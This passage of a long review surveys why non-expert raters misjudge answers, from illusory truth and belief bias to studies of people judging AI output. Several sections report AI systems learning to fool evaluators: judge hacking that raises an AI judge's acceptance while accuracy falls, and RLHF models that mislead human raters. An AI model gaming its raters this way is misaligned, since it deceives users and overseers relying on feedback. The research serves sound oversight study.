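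In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. One helpful hint, shown before a statement about which aircraft has no engine, was "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not". The helpful hints made students much more accurate, but repetition influenced them as much as it did after irrelevant hints. The model in which knowledge comes first still fitted better than the competing model, though not well. Knowledge probably limits the effect of repetition more than Fazio and colleagues thought, without removing it.

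Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) report in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* that repeating a claim doesn't make it seem truer if people think about its accuracy when they first see it. That should help raters, whose job is to judge answers as they read them.

### When the belief is wrong

The people in these experiments mostly had the right fact in memory. But someone with false background beliefs can do the plausibility check perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

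In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and many thought that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach's acid. When Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that a bacterium caused most ulcers, specialists found the idea implausible. If the neighbour had asked the pharmacist in 1985 for antibiotics to cure an ulcer, she would probably have turned him down as confidently as she did for the cold, because she would have believed that bacteria caused neither. This time she would have been wrong, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for their discovery.

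A listener who checks a claim against her beliefs does the same calculation whether those beliefs are true or false. Suppose she is 95% sure of something, and a source who is right 80% of the time tells her the opposite. By Bayes' rule, she should still be about 83% sure of her original belief. This protects her from an error if the belief is true, but leads her to reject a correction if it is false. She also has some reason to trust the source less in future, so a false belief can make her doubt people who are usually right.

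Marsh, Cantor and Brashier argue in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* (2016) that the same processes produce both accurate knowledge and false beliefs, so there is no separate process that people could learn to avoid. They also argue that accurate knowledge and false beliefs can compete in memory. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found signs of this competition in 2012, when they asked 150 adults to judge scientific statements as quickly as possible. People were slower and less accurate on true statements that conflict with intuition, such as that the earth goes around the sun, than on true statements that fit it, such as that the moon goes around the earth. This happened even though they had learned the counterintuitive facts at school.

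### Belief bias

False beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from premises, and told them to assume that the premises were true. Here is one pair of premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

The premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because they could still be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things. But everyone knows the second conclusion is true. The table gives the percentage of each kind of conclusion that people accepted.

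| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | 89% | 56% |
| Doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call the tendency to accept arguments for conclusions one already believes belief bias. People still paid attention to logic, but less so when they believed the conclusion. They were 46 percentage points more likely to accept an unbelievable conclusion when it followed from the premises, compared with 18 points for a believable one. This partly supports Mercier's view that a good argument can win people over to something they find implausible, but people still accepted most bad arguments for conclusions they already believed.

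One explanation is that people examine reasoning closely only when they dislike its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion only makes people readier to say that it follows, without making their reasoning worse. On either account, a listener with a false belief will accept too many bad arguments for it and too few good arguments against it.

People also look harder for flaws in evidence when they dislike the result. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it did and the other that it didn't. The researchers swapped the results between the two research designs for different readers, so that the quality of the designs couldn't explain which study each side preferred. Students on both sides thought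 the study that agreed with them was better conducted, though they could find flaws in either design.

It is sometimes reasonable to look for mistakes in a study because its conclusion seems wrong, as it would be if a study concluded that water doesn't put out fires. A reader who wrongly doubts that vaccines work has the same reason to look for mistakes in a trial that shows they do, and since no trial is perfect, she will usually find some. Knowing more about research methods could then give her more objections to good studies, unless she applies that knowledge equally to the studies she likes.

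### Misjudging how much one knows

Beliefs can also be correct but not cover the question. People would be safer if they noticed when this happened, but they can misjudge their own ability. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) tested Cornell students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they compared with other students. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

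Kruger and Dunning argued that a person needs much the same skills to recognise a right answer as to give one. In one of their experiments, students looked at how others had answered the grammar test. The best students then judged their own standing more accurately, but the worst did not. In another, the researchers gave some students a short lesson on the kind of logic behind the card puzzle with E, K, 4 and 7. Afterwards the weakest of them were better at judging how badly they had done, because they could now see their mistakes.

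Critics think that much of the pattern is statistical. If everybody guessed the 65th percentile, whatever their skill, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by more than 20. The worst students would look especially unaware, even though nobody had any insight into their own skill. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that the results came from people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, combined with unreliable tests, since some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's intelligence scores with their own estimates, using methods that avoid sorting people into quarters. They found little evidence that low scorers judged themselves less accurately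 than others.

Kruger, Dunning and their colleagues replied in 2008 with studies that corrected for unreliable tests or offered people up to $100 for an accurate estimate. The weakest performers still overestimated themselves. In two large studies published in 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths found that their data were best fit by a model in which weak performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right. The effect is probably real but smaller than the famous graph suggests. In the original study, the best students rated themselves higher than the worst students did, which contradicts the popular idea that it found ignorant people to be more confident than experts.

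This dispute hardly matters to anyone who relies on novices' judgments. If the critics are right that nearly everyone rates themselves somewhat above average, a person's opinion of her own ability is still poor evidence of it.

Kruger and Dunning noted that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild a car engine. People are more likely to overestimate themselves on subjects they know something about. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew various financial terms, including invented ones such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim that they knew the invented terms. In a similar test on biology, the same thing happened even after the researchers warned people that some of the terms didn't exist.

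### Texts that are easy to read

Writing that is easy to understand can make people rely more on their own judgment, as a little knowledge can. In *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues gave people without medical training short arguments about medical questions. Some versions were easy to understand, while others used technical terms without explaining them. People found the easy versions more convincing and were more willing to decide about the claim without an expert's help after reading them.

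In 2017, Scharrer's group found a similar effect with real articles. When people read articles written for the public, they agreed with them more, felt surer of their judgments, and saw less need to consult an expert than when they read articles written for specialists. A plain explanation lets readers understand a claim but usually doesn't give them enough information to check it. For example, a reader can easily follow the argument for the heart drugs without being able to tell whether it is true.

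The experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying don't necessarily conflict with this, because those explanations were still easy to follow even with the added scientific phrase. Text that sounds scientific but is mostly understandable may therefore be the most persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

### Experts outside their field

Experts have good reason to trust their own judgment, but that trust can mislead them in another subject. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer.

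Ballantyne considers several defenses a trespasser might offer. The most interesting is that his skills carry over. Sometimes they do, and a physicist may well be able to follow the statistics in a medical paper. But to know whether his skills are enough, he has to know what else the question requires, which people learn in the other field. Ballantyne concludes that experts should usually be much less confident when they trespass. He also points out that many questions belong to several fields at once, so an expert can trespass while answering what looks like a question in her own field.

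In 1999, an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of one unexplained cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and that the chance of two was therefore about 1 in 73 million, the first figure squared. Meadow was an expert on children's illnesses, but the warrant for multiplying the figures comes from probability theory, and it holds only if the two deaths are independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby this way may well be more likely to lose another.

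The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the calculation in 2001. Its members knew less than Meadow about cot deaths, but they were qualified to object because the mistake was statistical. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist hadn't disclosed some test results. The jurors had heard a real expert speak on what seemed to be his own subject, so checking his credentials would only have reassured them.

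### Why novices get no warning

People usually notice when they can't answer a question. In the experiment by Beucler and colleagues, participants who got an ordinary question wrong were 40% confident on average, compared with 72% for those who got a distorted question wrong. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers counted "don't know" as a wrong answer. But the difference makes sense, because people notice when they try to recall a fact they don't know, while nothing alerts them when they fail to think of an objection. These participants mostly knew the facts, which may be why they had any doubts, and a novice who doesn't know them lacks that reason for doubt.

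A novice can sometimes find gaps in her knowledge by trying to explain the subject. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out how each one worked, step by step, people rated their understanding lower. But this helps only when the explanation breaks down, and the pharmacist could easily have explained how a very slow liquid sags over the centuries.

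A more useful question for her would have been how she would have found out if the story were false. Her training had covered common misuses of antibiotics, and customers had probably given her plenty of practice since. She had never studied glass, and nobody had ever corrected her about it. People can ask this question about any claim without knowing the subject, although they may overestimate their knowledge, as the people who claimed to know about annualized credit did.

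## How much advantage the true answer keeps when raters know little

A rater comparing two answers usually has to pick one, whereas the pharmacist didn't have to decide whether the story about glass was true. How often the rater picks the true answer depends on how likely she is to have the knowledge she needs and on how she chooses without it.

### A simple model of a rater

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. A rater compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. With probability k, she has the knowledge that the check needs, and she picks the correct answer with probability a. Otherwise she goes by presentation, such as how fluent and confident each answer sounds, and picks the correct one with probability s. Her overall chance of picking the correct answer is

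P = ka + (1 − k)s

Suppose one rater in five has the knowledge (k = 0.2) and those who have it are right 95% of the time (a = 0.95). If presentation favours neither answer, s is 0.5, and P is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. The true answer keeps a modest advantage, which comes entirely from the raters who know the subject. If the false answer tends to sound better, s is lower. At s = 0.4, P is 0.51, and at s = 0.3 it is 0.43, so raters prefer the false answer more often than not.

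Raters favour the truth when P is above 0.5. If s is below 0.5, this requires

k > (0.5 − s) / (a − s)

The table gives this threshold for the three cases, with a kept at 0.95. It also gives the score gap, which is how much higher the reward model should score the true answer.

| s | P when k = 0.2 | Score gap | k needed to favour the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | +0.36 | anything above 0 |
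| 0.4 | 0.51 | +0.04 | more than 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.28 | more than 0.31 |

When few raters know the subject, P depends much more on s than on a. At s = 0.3, making the knowledgeable raters infallible would raise P only from 0.43 to 0.44, while raising s to 0.4 would raise it to 0.51. If uninformed raters always chose the false answer (s = 0), more than half of all raters would need to know the subject for P to exceed 0.5.

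The experiments with irrelevant neuroscience suggest how s might change. If technical phrases mainly raise the ratings of wrong answers, as they did for bad explanations in the original study, s will fall. If they raise the ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, as in the later replication, s will stay about the same.

### How training on approval could lower s

Developers use raters' judgments to change the AI system, so its answers keep shifting towards whatever raters approve of. This doesn't teach the raters about the subject, so their knowledge stays roughly the same.

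Suppose half of a system's wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished. Uninformed raters prefer the correct answer to a clumsy wrong one 60% of the time, but to a polished wrong one only 30% of the time. The average s is 0.45, and P is 0.55. Training reduces the clumsy wrong answers, because raters usually reject them, and encourages the polished ones, because raters usually prefer them to the truth. Once only the polished ones remain, s falls to 0.3 and P to 0.43, even though the raters know as much as before. The system need not intend to mislead them for this to happen.

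The errors may also move to subjects where raters know less, which would lower k as well, the chance that a rater has the knowledge needed for a particular pair of answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Some effects work in the other direction. Raters with the right knowledge reward correct answers, so the system may make fewer mistakes overall. Training can also make correct answers more polished, and if it polishes correct and wrong answers equally, s should move back towards 0.5. But a question usually has many possible wrong answers and only one or a few right ones, so a search for whatever sounds best has more wrong answers to choose from. The net effect is an empirical question.

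In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school maths problems, rewarding them when a judge, also a language model, thought their answers were correct. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer, and its abilities stayed fixed. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than about four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. In one combination, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a smaller judge and the same model, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

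A judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children drawing pictures. The model correctly worked out that the children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. Checking the total requires only arithmetic, but the judge had to do the sum to find the error, and the rest of the answer gave no reason to doubt the total.

The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, the less the models could exploit it later, although with 12 combinations the size of this relationship is very uncertain. Wang also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by about five points, so an inability to learn doesn't explain why it made no progress under the judges. The smaller model showed no clear gain. These were very small models with AI judges, and human raters may be harder to fool or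 may be fooled by different things.

### Asking more raters

If one rater is unreliable, developers could ask several and take the majority's choice. The best-known argument for doing this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, larger odd-numbered groups are more likely to reach the right decision, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow.

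When each rater's chance of being correct, P, is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be correct. In the model, a majority of nine independent raters would choose the correct answer about 71% of the time with P = 0.59, but only about 33% of the time with P = 0.43. With 101 raters, the figures would be about 97% and 8%. On average, fewer than two of the nine raters know the subject, so the others can easily outvote them.

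If developers fit the reward model to every individual choice, adding raters only makes the estimate of the −0.28 gap more precise. If they first reduce each group of nine to its majority choice, the gap widens to about −0.7, and training favours the false answer more strongly.

Adding less skilled raters to an expert can make the group's verdict less accurate than hers alone. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, and developers add two novices who guess. The majority of the three is right only 72.5% of the time, because the novices outvote the expert whenever they agree on the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better.

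### When raters make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption that voters judge independently is unlikely to hold for raters, even if they never talk to each other. Anything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence or shared concepts, makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. Raters all read the same two answers, so if one is wrong but unusually well written, most of those who don't know the subject will be tempted to choose it.

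The average value of s can hide this. Suppose that on half of the questions the true answer sounds better and uninformed raters choose it 80% of the time, while on the other half they choose it only 20% of the time. The average is still 0.5, and a single rater is still right 59% of the time. But P is 0.83 on the first half and 0.35 on the second. A majority of nine would be right about 99% of the time on the first half and 17% on the second, or 58% overall, which is slightly worse than one rater alone. With more raters, the overall figure would approach 50%, because the majority would nearly always be right on the first half and wrong on the second.

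This is an example of a more general result by the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann. They assume that voters are independent only once their shared circumstances are fixed. In a very large group, the majority is then almost always right when the circumstances favour the truth, right half the time when they favour neither side, and almost always wrong otherwise. For raters, those circumstances include the wording of the answers, which training changes.

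*SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much a vote's error varies. If each of K judges has an error rate of ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Adding raters steadily reduces the variance when the correlation ρ is zero, but makes no difference when ρ is one. In the example with two halves, the correlation is about 0.24, so nine raters reduce the variance only about as much as three independent raters would, and even thousands would reduce it little more than four independent raters would. The formula also understates the problem, because it describes how much the vote varies and not whether it settles on the truth. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

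*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction. A procedure that relies on human judgments can overcome random errors by collecting enough judgments. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to use different questions.

Systematic errors may also spread further during training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using different graders to provide the reward. One grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule with no pattern a model could learn. After training, it accepted about 84% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of their wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised which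 wrong answers the grader accepted.

Another grader, an AI judge with a strict threshold, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, in one model's training. The trained model then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had previously known, although none of these had been in its training. A majority vote of five AI judges caused much the same loss, because the judges tended to make the same errors. The trained models could still give most of the right answers when the researchers stopped them from saying "I don't know", so they had become less willing to answer but had kept the knowledge. Random errors by raters may therefore do less harm than the same number of errors on one subject.

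### What an argument should be worth to a novice

So far, s has described what uninformed raters do. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2006) propose that listeners should evaluate arguments using Bayes' rule. The listener starts with some odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by a ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hahn and Oaksford use "force" to mean the change an argument produces, and this ratio is one way to measure it.

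Hahn and Oaksford use the theory to explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength. "The drug is toxic because a toxic effect was observed" usually seems stronger than "the drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed". Suppose a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that the drug is toxic by 14. A negative result multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only about 3. If the test detected just 10% of toxic drugs, a negative result would multiply those odds by less than 1.1. Hahn and Oaksford say that "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is weak partly because nobody has a good way to detect ghosts, and partly because most people already think ghosts unlikely.

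*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies the theory to other classical fallacies, such as begging the question. An argument that merely repeats its conclusion is logically valid, but it has a ratio of one, so it changes nothing.

A novice usually can't estimate the ratio, because that takes knowledge of the subject. In 1985, somebody could have truthfully told a patient that no large trial had shown that encainide killed people. This was almost no evidence that the drug was safe, because nobody had yet run a trial that could have shown it, but the patient would have had to know that to discount the argument. The same sentence can therefore change an expert's and a novice's odds by very different amounts, even if they start with the same odds.

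A novice could instead treat the argument itself as evidence, much as Goldman's novice does with an expert's performance in a debate, by asking how likely she would be to see such a good case for the claim if it were false. Suppose an AI system can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A convincing case then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of those figures, about 2.4, so a novice who started at even odds should be 70% confident. If training improves the system's writing until the figures are 98% and 90%, she should be only 52% confident. If the system can make an equally convincing case for either side, the ratio is one and she learns nothing from its arguments. But she can't directly see that the ratio has changed, and may go on trusting convincing cases as much as before.

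Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* extends the Bayesian account to include source reliability, which combines multiplicatively with the argument's content. Source reliability is little help to a rater comparing two answers from the same AI system.

Critics of the theory point out that it has trouble representing complete ignorance. Suppose an urn holds white balls and coloured ones, and the coloured ones are half red and half blue. Somebody who knows nothing else might put the chance of drawing a white ball at one half, because a ball is either white or coloured, or at one third, because it is white, red or blue. Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody is completely ignorant about everything, and that the starting point needn't matter because anyone who draws enough balls will end up with a good estimate. That reply doesn't help a rater much if nobody tells her which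 answers were right, because judging more pairs of answers then gives her no way to correct her starting estimate.

The theory also helps explain why s can fall below 0.5. This happens when uninformed raters trust some feature of the answers that is associated with being false. Ignorance alone can't cause it, because a rater who knew that both arguments were worthless to her could toss a coin, and s would be 0.5.

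### What the model leaves out

The model divides raters into those who have the knowledge and those who don't, but knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose 10% of raters know the subject well and are right 95% of the time, 30% know a little and are right 60% of the time, and the rest are right 30% of the time. P is then about 0.46. But a little knowledge can mislead. The pharmacist found the story about glass more believable because she knew that liquids sink. If raters with some knowledge were right only 20% of the time on questions like that, P would be about 0.34. Experts can also share a false belief, as they did about ulcers, so a can be below 0.5.

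The model also assumes that one answer is correct and the other is not. Often both are partly right, and raters may reasonably prefer one for its clarity or tone. Fluency that misleads them in one comparison may be a virtue in another, so it is hard to simply tell them to ignore it.

Raters who don't know the subject may realise this, and developers could let them abstain. In the case where s = 0.3 and P = 0.43, suppose half of the uninformed raters abstain. One third of the remaining raters then know the subject, instead of one fifth, and P rises to about 0.52. The true answer regains its advantage once about 44% of the uninformed raters abstain. It might be easier to get raters to recognise their ignorance than to find more who know the answer.

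How well this would work depends on whether the raters most likely to be wrong are the ones who abstain. The research on self-assessment suggests that many raters, especially those who know a little, would misjudge whether to abstain. But people's confidence does give some indication of their accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics after reading a debate between two AI systems. Overall, 61% of their judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These high-confidence judgments made up only 28% of the total.

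These participants had just read arguments for both sides, so a rater who sees two answers without rebuttals might have worse reasons for being confident. A developer who kept only the confident judgments would also lose nearly three quarters of the data, probably most of all on the subjects raters know least about. On those subjects, the system would rely mainly on what it learned from easier questions.

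## Raters judging AI answers outside their field

In the simple model of a rater, k is the chance that she has the knowledge needed for a question. It depends on the question, what she can look up, and whom she can ask. Researchers have tested people on hard questions while letting them use a search engine, read an AI system's answer, or question the system. Most of the AI systems they used are between two and four years old, so the experiments are better evidence about raters than about how convincing current systems are.

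### Half an hour with a search engine

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions on biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one answered 65% correctly, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would average 25%.

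If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, these figures put k at about 12% for the outsiders and 53% for the experts. These estimates are crude, because someone who half understands a question may rule out one option or fall for a tempting one. But they suggest that capable people with half an hour and a search engine had the knowledge they needed for perhaps one question in eight.

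AI systems have since overtaken both groups. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96% for GPT-6 Astra on the same subset. The percentages for people come from the full set, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, an outsider who disagreed with Astra on these questions would nearly always be wrong. Her ratings would be most accurate if she accepted every answer, but then they couldn't help developers find the 4% that Astra gets wrong.

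### What experts and crowd workers reward

Experts and non-experts also give different reasons for preferring an answer. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, such as biology, law or history. These experts compared pairs of paragraph-length answers, written by Reddit users or a version of GPT-3, to questions in their field. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and explained their choice. The researchers then compared 50 of the explanations with 50 from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The crowd workers had rated answers from an earlier OpenAI system and could consult source documents.

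The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding reason 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd workers. Crowd workers more often preferred an answer because it was short or specific. Both groups mentioned ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding reason in each.

One expert noticed that an answer about blood clots contained the false claim that blood thinners break them down. Another compared two explanations of why people go bald on top. She chose the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes over the one that gave a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. Crowd workers with source documents can check whether the documents support an answer, but they have to know that genes matter to notice that genetics is missing.

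The two groups rated different questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Experts in the same field also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a complete answer is better than a clear one.

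*Style Over Substance* (2023) comes closer to measuring the truth advantage. Raters compared several kinds of answers, and the researchers scored each kind with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Among crowd workers, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. On the usual chess scale, an eight-point gap means the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. Expert raters were good but not perfect at spotting the factual errors. They also preferred longer answers more strongly than the crowd workers did, and both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes.

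Some of the gap between experts and crowd workers probably comes from effort and general skill. *LongEval* (2023) describes a test in which people looked for errors planted in summaries of stories. Crowd workers with good records were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The errors concerned the stories, so knowledge of a specialist field can't explain the difference. Comparing experts with anonymous crowd workers may therefore exaggerate how much domain knowledge matters. GPQA is better evidence on this point because its outsiders were skilled and spent a long time on each question.

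In two 2025 studies, laypeople judged medical and legal answers from AI and from professionals. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues had 300 people rate answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by GPT-3. The participants found the AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as the answers written by doctors. Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. Their preference doesn't show that the model's advice was as good as the lawyers', though it may have been.

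### Answers trained to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a small 2023 model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could refer to the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

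For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own. The table shows how often people misjudged the answers, and how much more often they approved wrong ones after training.

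| Task and source of the reward | Error rate before training | Error rate after training | Rise in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models gave right answers about as often after training as before, but people approved their answers more often. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

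These evaluators lacked time more than knowledge. The stories contained the answers, and the students were judging programs in their own field. But few people can read a story of that length in three minutes, and someone without time to use the evidence has to judge by how the argument sounds, much like someone who can't understand it.

In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups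 and switched to a newer model, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluation.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim about training, but it does less to weaken the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers once a model had learned to sound right. The faulty set-up also resembles a severe expertise mismatch, in which a question demands much more knowledge than its rater has. A reward model that learned from raters who couldn't tell true from false would also reward answers for sounding right. But a model that had the information it needed, unlike the one in the faulty set-up, could still give the right answer when that sounded best.

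### Questioning the system

A rater who can't judge an answer could ask the system about it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people recruited online in the UK. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. Participants first answered alone and said how likely they were to be right. They then talked with a language model and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on a typical question and weren't allowed to use the web.

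The instructions told participants that the model was usually right, but not always. They also suggested ways to catch its mistakes, such as asking about one specific fact, then resetting the conversation and asking again. The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the paper also names a June 2023 version of GPT-4 when it explains the design. The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly.

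Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant, so participants would have done better to copy the model's answers.

Participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. On average, the conversation multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. A person who started at even odds would have become 82% confident in a right answer and 69% confident in a wrong one.

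Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them still gave the right answer. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had favoured the right answer this time. Another 12 correct answers did not come from successful questioning. For example, four people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 conversations, about a fifth of the 192, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

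Contradictions are among the few faults a novice can find without knowing the subject. But Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a system that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently. Newer systems probably contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5 did, so these 40 cases may overstate how well the same people could do today.

Half of the participants had also read two arguments from the model before the conversation, one for each answer. This didn't make them more accurate overall, and it made their final probabilities less accurate. But when the model's own answer was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants, which is relevant to whether two models arguing opposite sides can help a judge. Some participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this made no detectable difference.

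The main result fits a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better, but worse than the AI when the AI was better. This makes sense, because a person improves on an AI's answers only if she knows when to overrule it.

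People also have to know what to tell the system. In a 2025 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When GPT-4o and two other models received the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. This was easier for Recchia's participants, who could send the model the whole question by pressing a button.

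### Gains that came from what people already knew

In an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects, and others tested understanding of a long text. Participants thought cross-examining the model had helped.

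Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who sent the model more messages were less likely to be right. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

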